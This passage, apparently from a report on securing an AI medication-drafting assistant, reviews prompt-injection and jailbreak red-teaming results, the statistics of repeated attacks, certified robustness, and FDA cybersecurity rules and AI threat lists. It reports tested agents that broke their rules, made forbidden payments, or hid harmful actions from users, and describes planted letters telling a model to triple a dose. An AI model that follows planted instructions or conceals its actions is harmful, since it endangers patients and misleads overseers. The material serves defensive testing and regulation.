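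A test by the security non-profit FAR.AI separates human skill from computing effort more clearly. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that unlock more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. On the model Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks. The researchers found 448 in total, so the 500 expert-guided attacks evidently yielded the other 385.

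Testers also vary in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, lists 4,508 participants in a November 2026 challenge, of whom only 1,179 broke any model. If a device maker hires two testers who find nothing, the result may reflect the testers' skill more than the product's security.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If planted text misleads the medication assistant in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

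$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. They were lower probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, so extra attempts add little once attacks have succeeded on the easy ones. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from a long series of attempts, but a single-attempt rate understates it far more.

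A test without a single success leaves room for doubt too. The ends of the usual 95% confidence interval after $n$ attempts are

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n} \ \text{(no successes)}, \qquad p_{\min} = 0.025^{1/n} \ \text{(all successes)}$$

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A product that withstood all 300 might therefore be as vulnerable as the assistant in the first calculation, which would more likely than not be breached within 100 attempts. Supporting a claim that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds would take about 37,000 attempts with no successes.

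Small tests in which attacks succeed are just as imprecise. In the thalidomide test by Lee and colleagues, five successes in five runs against GPT-5 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and four in five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The test is too small to rank the models, and Lee and colleagues sensibly reported no statistical comparison.

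These intervals also assume that the test attacks are a random sample of those the product will face. They never are, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, by an amount nobody can calculate.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants sent 1.8 million prompt injections to 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for instance by disclosing data or making a forbidden payment. Nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer, so a hospital should not treat a model's general ability as a sign of its security.

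*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with stricter rules. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final message. This resembles the case a hospital should fear most, in which the doctor sees a normal summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, emphasises that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

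The success rate depends on whether one counts attempts, submissions or scenarios. Across all models, the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 of them for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts and 12.8% of the submissions. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one participant beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A hospital that uses an agent for one job needs to know whether that job is among the 13.

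Dziemian and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weaker ones may therefore find nothing. Many attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally beaten, so one failed replay does not prove that a developer has fixed the fault.

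The rates probably overstate the danger from a single planted document, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But participants had only one turn, and a persistent attacker has more. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over several. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so one rate can't be calculated from the other.

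### Injection resistance in late 2026

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on Gray Swan's current benchmark, planted instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and Kimi are both open models, so a hospital that chooses one for privacy may be accepting a much greater risk of injection and would need stronger controls around it.

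In the November challenge, people attacking 24 models succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron.

OpenAI's own tests separate direct from indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, that amount to 0.01% and 2.87%. The failure rate has fallen proportionally more for direct attacks, but a medication assistant that reads other hospitals' letters mostly faces indirect ones.

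The leading companies' figures cannot be compared directly because, as VentureBeat points out, each company uses its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 3.77% on OpenAI's test and 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's. Results also depend on how hard the test is. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security vendor Alice tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Security vendors have an interest in difficult scenarios, and model makers in easy ones.

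All these tests measure resistance to planted commands, not to false medical facts like the planted diagnoses in the skin-lesion study.

### A test plan for the medication assistant

A test plan should specify what the attackers know. The automated attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full details. Real attackers can learn such details from leaks or former staff, so the maker should give its testers the system instructions, the filter settings and the dose limits.

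The plan should also state the budget. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two is above $14,200 by that method. A hospital can use the claim "we found nothing after spending $14,200" but not "the model resisted our attacks". FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and calls its standard a minimum, so a determined attacker with a new idea might still succeed for less.

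The test report should state the numbers of attempts and successes and what counted as an attempt. It should give the results for each scenario separately, because an average can hide a scenario in which the defence fails every time.

Testers need to attack the whole product, since the software around a model can make it safer or more exposed. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 3.7% of cases without the protective software in Anthropic's products and in none of 129 scenarios with it. By the formula above, the true rate with that software could still be as high as 2.8%. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but was more exposed when it operated a graphical interface. There, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with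 safeguards.

A complete test of the medication assistant starts with a letter that arrives through the hospital's normal import route and ends with the saved order and the doctor's screen. If the model ignores every planted instruction, the dose limit and the allergy check go untested. The testers should therefore also replace the model with a dummy that always does what the attacker wants, and see what gets through.

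The score should depend on the harm a patient would suffer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks make the assistant insult the doctor and one makes it triple a dose of a blood thinner. Counting all odd outputs equally gives a score of 2.1%, which obscures the one dangerous result. If an update stops the insults but allows three tripled doses, the score improves to 0.3% while the product becomes more dangerous.

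Lee and colleagues had five clinicians agree on a harm level for each scenario before they tested the models. The developer could do the same and use ordinary code to check the drug and dose in each saved order. Clinicians who have the original letter would judge the summaries, including any omissions. Nasr and colleagues warn against using another language model as the grader, because an attack can fool it too.

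The test must also measure whether the assistant can still complete its users' tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a filter, PromptGuard, that discarded every document it flagged. Under one kind of attack, it blocked slightly more than a rival defence, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. In a hospital, a discarded document might be the only record of a patient's allergy.

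The developer should repeat all this after every change to the model, the system instructions or the settings. Cisco found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. The Cisco researchers would hold back any new version whose attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points for the worst kinds of attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, a developer would need to try about 750 different attacks on each version, not one attack in 750 wordings.

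### Does red teaming prove anything?

Critics say that red teaming is unsystematic, that testers try what occurs to them and stop when the money runs out, and that the large number they report reassures buyers without proving anything.

Research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm supports part of this. Help Net Security reports that the researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on both. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At its worst, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked, against 11 of 40 for the other copy. The gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools found a few tricks and then reworded them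 thousands of times. If so, a vendor that advertises "thousands of attacks" may have tested very few distinct ones.

The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique rather than a new wording. Standard attacks on a public benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against models trained with it, but attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

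A developer can also organise testing by drawing the test cases from the threat model. For the medication assistant, the developer would pair every route of attack, such as letters, scans and the doctor's own request, with every harm, such as an overdose or a hidden allergy, and report how many distinct techniques the testers tried for each pair. The buyer can then see which pairs were not tested.

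Even an orderly test cannot prove that a product is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Their study is also the best reply to the critics. A product with several of the 12 defences could meet every item on a checklist covering injection filters, training the model against attacks, and marking outside text in the prompt. People had to try to break the defences to show how little protection they gave. Similarly, Mindgard found that a false dose in Doctronic's chatbot carried over into later chats, a flaw that a checklist could miss because it depended on how two parts of the product worked together.

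Checklists are still useful because they make sure nobody forgets routine work, such as the penetration and fuzz tests that regulators expect for the surrounding software. In red teaming, a successful attack that would harm a patient is a good reason to stop a release, but a failed attack is only a weak reason to go ahead. The case for release therefore has to rest mainly on controls that still work when the model is manipulated.

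### What a formal guarantee can cover

Certified robustness promises more than a test can. It is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's output. One well-known method for image classifiers, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading answer wins with probability at least $p$, no change smaller than

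$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With brightness running from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit $R$ is about 0.58.

That would cover a faint adversarial perturbation spread across a scan, and even text so pale that it alters 1,000 pixels by 1% each, a change of size 0.32. A visible word that turns 1,000 black pixels white has a size of about 32, far outside the limit. The guarantee also requires a fixed list of answers, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", because it depends on counting a majority, and two correct radiology reports rarely share the same wording. The proof shows only that the answer stays the same, so a model that misses a tumour in the clean scan will still miss it after a change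 within the limit.

For text, it is hard to define a limit on the attacker's changes. Adding the single word "not" to a letter can reverse its meaning, while a rewritten paragraph may mean the same as before. A developer can build a filter that deletes each short stretch of a text in turn, checks what remains, and rejects the text if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, adding a passage no longer than the deleted stretches cannot disguise it. For a letter of 1,000 tokens and passages of up to 20, this takes roughly 20,000 checks. The method does not stop a sentence that the filter would not recognise as harmful, such as a false statement that the patient has no allergies.

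Proofs work much better for the ordinary code around the model than for the model. If the dose check accepts weights up to 300 kg in steps of 0.1 kg and whole-milligram doses up to 1,000 mg, there are three million combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. But a 500-token letter drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than $10^{2{,}349}$ possible versions, and no test or proof covers how a large generative model will respond to each of them. The proof for the dose check assumes that the weight in the record is right and that the limit is safe, which clinicians have to confirm.

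## The FDA's cybersecurity rules for medical devices

Companies often have to send the FDA a file of evidence before they can sell a new medical device in the United States, and for most devices with software, that file must now cover deliberate attacks. If the medication assistant counts as a device, the file would include its threat model, attack tests and update plans.

### What the law requires

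Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It applies to submissions made since 29 March 2023 for "cyber devices", which include software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA interprets the internet condition broadly. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or even a USB port that only service technicians use is enough, because a device that can connect may end up connected even if its maker didn't intend it.

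The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, so a company would struggle to justify handling security reports the way Doctronic's support desk handled Mindgard's. The maker must also maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure. It must also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM).

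For known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but not critical, the law requires device makers to release patches on a regular cycle and justify its length. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk, they must release patches as soon as possible, outside the cycle. The FDA expects the length of the cycle to depend on risk, so a surgical robot would need a shorter one than a connected thermometer. The agency adds that attackers can use a seemingly harmless device to reach others on the same network.

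A maker that neglects the required security processes commits a prohibited act. The FDA can also reject a product. In one FDA example, the maker of alarm software for a nursing station omits encryption that would protect against a newly identified threat. If the maker's test data did not resolve the concern, the FDA would probably refuse clearance.

These duties apply only to devices that need a submission to the FDA. Section 524B does not apply to the medication assistant if it falls outside device regulation as decision-support software. A device already on sale before March 2023 comes under the law only when its maker changes it enough to need a new review.

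### What the FDA recommends

Most of the detail is in the FDA's February 2026 guidance, which is not binding. "Should" in an FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a maker may choose another approach that satisfies the law. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the February revision made only minor changes, to align the guidance with a new quality system regulation. That regulation is binding and took effect on 2 February 2026. It requires makers to run documented processes for risk management and software validation, which may have to cover security.

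FDA inspectors also have a new compliance manual, in force since the same day, that includes a section on cybersecurity, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026). A maker that describes good processes in its file may therefore have to show an inspector that it follows them.

The amount of documentation a device needs depends on its security risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little, but the same thermometer needs much more if it controls a treatment. The FDA separates security risk from the software's general risk, because the harm software could do doesn't determine how easy it is to attack.

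### The file for the medication assistant

The FDA recommends separate safety and security risk assessments, along with a method for passing findings from the security assessment to the safety assessment. One of its examples shows why a single assessment is not enough. A clinician encounters a software fault so rare that the manufacturer accepts the risk in its safety assessment. An attacker who learns what triggers the fault could make it happen all the time.

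Makers also have to assess security risks years ahead. If a penetration tester can exploit a weakness before release, the FDA assumes it will become easier to exploit during the product's life. The FDA wants makers to remove any flaw listed in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

The threat model should state its assumptions. The FDA suggests assuming that hospital networks are "inherently hostile" and that an adversary on the network can alter, drop and replay messages. Such an adversary could change a kidney test result sent to the medication assistant, block the message that reports an allergy, or resend last year's weight. Digital signatures can expose the altered result, and timestamps can expose the old weight. A dropped message is harder to notice, so the software has to treat missing data as unknown.

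The same assumption needs to cover documents. The FDA's advice on authentication covers proving that information came from a known source and that nobody altered it on the way. A referral letter can pass both checks and still contain a planted instruction, because the attacker may have added it at the clinic or written the text that the clinic copied. The maker can include "every outside document is hostile" among its assumptions. A reviewer could reasonably ask for this, since the FDA wants the threat model to include risks from other connected systems.

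The file also contains diagrams and explanations that the FDA calls security architecture views. There are at least four:

- The global system view covers the product and everything it connects to, including the hospital's network and the cloud. For the medication assistant, it would show the foundation model's supplier and every route by which a document can arrive.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the maker would prevent or respond to an attack that affects many patients at once.
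- The updateability view follows a software update from the maker's server to the device, including the parts of the route that the maker does not control.
- The security use case views cover individual functions, such as sending data or delivering treatment, in states such as start-up and standby.

The FDA's example for the second view is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart at once, with too few nurses to watch every patient. A failure in the medication assistant could be harder to notice. If 40 hospitals each produce 500 drafts a day, and 2% of the drafts are for blood thinners, one altered dosing guideline reaches 400 patients a day. If the change went unnoticed for three days, 1,200 patients would need to be checked. The view should therefore show who can change the guideline, how the maker would notice a change, and how the maker could switch off the affected function everywhere.

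For each component in the SBOM, the FDA asks whether its supplier still maintains it and when support ends. The maker also lists every known vulnerability, how it was found, and what controls address it. These requests suit a database library better than a foundation model. "Model X, version 4, supported until June" is a valid entry, but a reviewer can't tell from it how the model reacts to a planted instruction. The end-of-support date is still useful because suppliers retire models. The FDA wants a plan for replacing third-party components when support ends, and for the medication assistant that would mean testing a different model from the beginning.

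### The security tests

The FDA names four types of testing for the file. All of them apply to the medication assistant, though with different value.

| Test | What the maker submits | Example for the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Evidence that the product meets each security requirement | The model that reads letters has no access to tools |
| Threat mitigation | Evidence that the controls work against the threats in the threat model and the four views | The dose check blocks an overdose after a letter has fooled the model |
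| Vulnerability testing | Results of searches for flaws, using unexpected inputs, scans and code analysis | The letter importer survives damaged files |
| Penetration testing | A report on skilled testers' attempts to find and exploit weaknesses | Testers try to get from a letter to a changed order |

Requirements tests depend on clear requirements. It is easy to test that no draft exceeds the patient's maximum dose, but harder to test that no summary omits anything clinically important, because the summary's wording varies and clinicians may disagree about what is important. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes the FDA's latest thinking on generative devices for not explaining how makers should write requirements for products with varying outputs, even though those requirements determine the criteria for passing a test. She thinks this question should come before any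 discussion of risk and evaluation.

Vulnerability testing includes fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program many malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. Other tools scan the finished product for known flaws, identify third-party components inside compiled files, or search the code for built-in passwords. The FDA also wants makers to look at chaining, where an attacker combines several weaknesses that seem minor separately. Chaining is especially relevant to AI products, as the false dose stored in Doctronic's chatbot showed.

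Fuzz testing works well on the software that opens letters, reads laboratory messages and checks doses, because those programs expect a particular format and a crash is easy to detect. A language model accepts any text, so no input is malformed in the same sense. It also rarely crashes. When it fails, it writes a fluent but wrong draft, which the fuzzing tool cannot detect unless someone has given it the right answer. Code analysis is even less useful. The weights of a foundation model are numbers, so a tool cannot search them for a bad command, and the maker of a product built on a rented model does not have the weights anyway.

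The FDA is more specific about penetration tests. The report should cover five things:

1. how independent the testers were from the developers, and what technical expertise they had
2. the scope of the test
3. its duration
4. the methods
5. the results, findings and observations

Independent testers can work inside the company, but the FDA says a third party may sometimes be necessary because testers who answer to the developers may struggle to make sure they deal with the weaknesses the test reveals. If an outside firm did the testing, the maker should submit the firm's original report, not a summary of its own. The maker should add its assessment of each finding, including its reasons for leaving anything unrepaired. If it postpones a repair to a later version, it should say when that version will be released, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take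 to reach them.

These rules make it harder to hide a bad result, but the maker still chooses the testers, pays them and sets the scope. A reviewer learns little from "no critical findings" without knowing what was tested and for how long. Six weeks of work on the whole product is much stronger evidence than three days on the login page. For the medication assistant, the scope is worth reading first, because a supplier's terms might forbid attacks on its model. The test could then cover everything except the model, the part most open to manipulation, and the report would still be accurate and include every item on the FDA's list.

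The list also omits two items that matter for a language model. The first is the number of attempts and successes, which matters less for ordinary code because an exploit usually works again if the tester repeats the same steps. The second is how much the testers knew about the defences, which made a large difference in the study of 12 defences. The maker can include both voluntarily under methods and results, and FDA reviewers can ask for them.

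If applied carefully, the FDA's rules suit the parts of the medication assistant that limit what a manipulated model can do. The FDA says that no device "is, or can be, completely secure", and that makers should treat a known vulnerability they cannot fully remove as a reasonably foreseeable risk and consider additional controls. Prompt injection is such a vulnerability. A maker would have a strong file if it demonstrated that a dose limit works even with a completely hostile model, but a weak one if it reported prompt injection as "mitigated by the supplier's safety training".

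### The FDA's list of AI threats

The guidance mentions AI only in passing. A draft guidance from January 2025, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), has more on it and gives seven examples of threats:

| Threat | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false or altered training data |
| Model inversion or theft | Uses forged inputs to extract details of the model or copy it |
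| Model evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive data used in training or operation |
| Overfitting | Makes the model too dependent on particular data, so it handles altered patient data badly |
| Model bias | Manipulates training data, or plants backdoors, so the model treats some cases wrongly |
| Performance drift | Shifts the input data gradually until the model becomes unreliable |

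The last three are familiar quality problems that also occur without an attacker. Listing them as threats is useful because a team that notices falling accuracy might otherwise assume the patient population has changed and never check for tampering.

The FDA's list does not include prompt injection or misuse of the model's tools. The FDA does not present the list as complete, and a manufacturer could count a planted instruction as evasion. But the definition of evasion refers to "incorrect classifications", which better fits a model that sorts skin lesions than one that drafts orders.

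The FDA proposes countering evasion by training the model on attacks and checking that inputs match expected patterns. Such checks are harder to apply to a referral letter, which can be about anything, than to a potassium result. Nasr and colleagues also broke all the training-based defences they tested. The FDA suggests countering poisoning by validating data and comparing cryptographic hashes, which the maker can do for its own fine-tuning data but not for the supplier's. It also lists watermarking among its answers to forged data, which seems misplaced because it describes a watermark as a way to prove who owns a model.

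At a minimum, the draft calls for fuzz testing and penetration testing, with an explanation of why the tests suit the model's risks. That explanation may be the most useful requirement for a generative product, because a maker would struggle to justify a standard network penetration test for a model that reads letters from strangers.

### CR515 and the questions reviewers ask

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, has published a longer list of threats in CR515:2025, a consensus report on the security of devices with machine learning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* explains that the report lists 15 types of threat across the life of a model and links each risk to patient safety. Besides poisoning, evasion and the extraction of training data, the threats include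 attacks on the software supply chain, such as a compromised machine-learning library, and manipulation of a model's output while it is running. In the medication assistant, the last of these could be malicious code that changes a dose after the model writes it and before the doctor sees it. A check on the finished order would catch the change, but none of the tests on the model would.

The FDA has recognised the report, which gives it some weight in submissions. But an expert quoted by the trade magazine 24x7 objected that the report does not explain how it would fit into existing design controls, leaving "significant room for varying interpretations". AAMI has no immediate plans to turn the report into a full standard.

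In practice, FDA reviewers' questions may matter more than any document. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI products, on topics such as data control and poisoning. Some clients were surprised to get these questions about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port, or about products whose earlier versions had needed no security documents. The firm gives no numbers and benefits when clients feel they need advice, but its account fits the FDA's broad reading of section 524B, under which a single port is enough for the section to apply.

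### Does the 2026 discussion paper deal with attackers?

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its first broad account of how it might regulate these devices. The paper is a list of ideas and questions, not FDA guidance. On the paper's web page, the agency says that it sets no expectations for evidence and leaves open whether the law would allow the approaches it discusses.

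The paper warns that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, as quoted by Digital Health Insights. This problem also affects security testing. Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on the licensing of doctors, who take exams and work under supervision but aren't tested on every case. A device would first have to pass benchmarks and then, depending on its risk, go through one of several clinical evaluations, from a review of past cases to a prospective study.

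The FDA's discussion paper addresses deliberate attack only as a small part of this scheme. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten benchmark elements the FDA paper proposes. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", covers adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually drift off topic. A device also fails this element if it refuses too much. That is a sensible addition for the medication assistant, because a filter that blocks too many letters can also do harm.

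Some of the other elements would help indirectly. One tests whether results hold up when testers repeat or reword a question, which handles varying outputs better than the older guidance does. Another tests doses that depend on weight and kidney function. A third, for agents, tests for human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

The risk framework places each function on a grid according to how independently it acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The grid does not measure how easily an attacker could exploit the function, which is what the FDA's security guidance relies on. Two medication assistants that draft the same orders would get the same position even if one used only the hospital's own records and the other read letters from anyone. The FDA could reply that the security guidance still applies to both products. But reviewers would then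 have to combine two assessments that measure different things, and under the paper's benchmarks a planted instruction would count more as a question of good behaviour than of security.

Benchmarks are also a weak way to measure resistance to attack. Lenz describes them as reusable tests and datasets that measure performance at one point in time. The FDA is concerned that a model may have already seen public test questions during training, and the 12 retested defences showed that resisting known attacks proves little about security. The comparison with doctors also fails here, because a model that answers every exam question about a dose correctly can still follow a sentence hidden in a letter that tells it to triple the dose, which a doctor who has passed the exams is unlikely to do.

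The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted and costs less at the stage when small companies have no income. Lenz is sceptical because the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

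For ordinary errors, Innolitics has a good case. Monitoring is much less suited to attacks on individual patients. One option in the paper is for independent clinicians to review a sample of real outputs. If they reviewed a random 1% of drafts and an attacker targeted three patients, the chance that the sample would include any of the three is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%$$

The reviewers would then still have to notice what was wrong. Another option, monitoring for gradual changes in performance, would miss three bad drafts among thousands. A device that reads outside documents should therefore not get a lighter security review before release in exchange for this monitoring. Monitoring can be better targeted, for example by checking every blocked order and every draft that differs sharply from the hospital's own record.

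More than 500 comments arrived, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and foundation model companies among others, supported the two-axis grid but wanted objective criteria for placing products on it. It argued that without them, makers would describe similar products differently, and small differences in wording could lead to very different burdens. It also preferred tests of specific clinical tasks to claims about general competence. Task-specific tests would suit security testing too, since a model may resist attacks in one task and fail in another.

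The Chamber also wants the consequences axis to account for whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care. This would move the medication assistant towards the lower-risk end, because a doctor signs every order. The trial with 225 physicians suggests that this adjustment should be limited, because a doctor's signature reduces the risk from a subverted model but doesn't remove it.

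Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do now. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly need changes in the law. Lenz thinks the ideas for evaluation before release fit existing processes and only the monitoring might need new powers. Either way, makers will wait for formal guidance. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said this is the goal, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the key guidance took years.

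### Files on foundation models

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it, so the device maker remains responsible for a component it cannot inspect. The discussion paper proposes a partial remedy, the Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would send the FDA confidential information, and a device maker could cite it in a submission with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists what the FDA would like in the file, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, guardrails, and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

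This would give reviewers information that the maker of the medication assistant might never obtain. The commitment to announce updates could matter most, because it would directly address the problem of models being replaced without notice. But confidentiality limits the benefit, because if only the FDA can read about a weakness, the maker cannot design around it and the hospital does not know it exists.

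Filing would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks suppliers might file to attract medical customers. That could work for suppliers for which medical customers are important, but a company selling to more than a hundred industries may see little reason to show a regulator its training data. Device makers have more leverage through contracts, and Covington notes that the FDA has asked for views on contractual and technical ways to detect a supplier's changes.

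The FDA could fix one weakness in its existing guidance without waiting for a new framework. When a maker submits a modified device, the amount of security evidence depends on whether the change is likely to affect security. New encryption or a new update mechanism counts as such a change. The guidance's examples of changes unlikely to affect security include a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connections as they were. Replacing one foundation model with another could fit that description. Given the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's tests, such a swap could greatly change the product's vulnerability to planted instructions.

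The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask for new attack tests. A maker should not count on a reviewer to notice. It would be better for the FDA to state that changing the foundation model or the system instructions may affect security.

### Is a yearly test enough?

The FDA recommends testing a device's security after release at regular intervals that match the risk, "e.g., annually". A year is an example, not a limit, but companies tend to treat examples in guidance as the norm.

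AI tools help people find security flaws faster. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the world's catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over 300 a day. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

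Monitoring, rather than the yearly test, is the main protection against flaws in known components. The maker can compare its SBOM with new vulnerability records every day and then judge which flaws an attacker could reach in its product. The monitoring plan under section 524B should already provide for this daily comparison. The SBOM has to be accurate, because if it omits the library that opens scanned letters, for example, the comparison will miss flaws in that library.

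Flaws in the maker's own code have no public record until someone finds them. If a flaw appears at a random time between yearly penetration tests, the next test is six months away on average, and an attacker with an AI tool can look for the flaw on any day before then. The maker can run the same kind of tool on every new version of its code and keep the yearly test for work that needs human judgement, such as combining weaknesses. Running the tools monthly would cut the average delay to about two weeks.

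More testing helps only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had only reached the software's maintainers. Medical devices take longer to fix because manufacturers must check that a patch does not disrupt the device's medical function, and hospitals must then install it.

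The FDA asks makers to measure the percentage of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from finding a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from the patch to its installation on all devices in use. A maker that takes 30 days each for patching and installation leaves hospitals exposed for 60 days, which may be too long. After PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, attackers broke into a researcher's decoy servers within five days, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Until the patch is installed, a hospital would need a temporary measure, such as cutting the assistant off from the internet while doctors place orders by hand.

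The foundation model needs a different testing schedule from the code, because no patch eliminates prompt injection. If the supplier releases a new version every two months, a yearly test would cover only one version in six. Each new version should be tested, and the yearly test should continue in order to catch new attack techniques. Between full tests, a short automated set of attacks can run every night. This would show if a known attack had started working again, but it could miss new ones.

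## Cybersecurity under the EU's AI Act and medical device law

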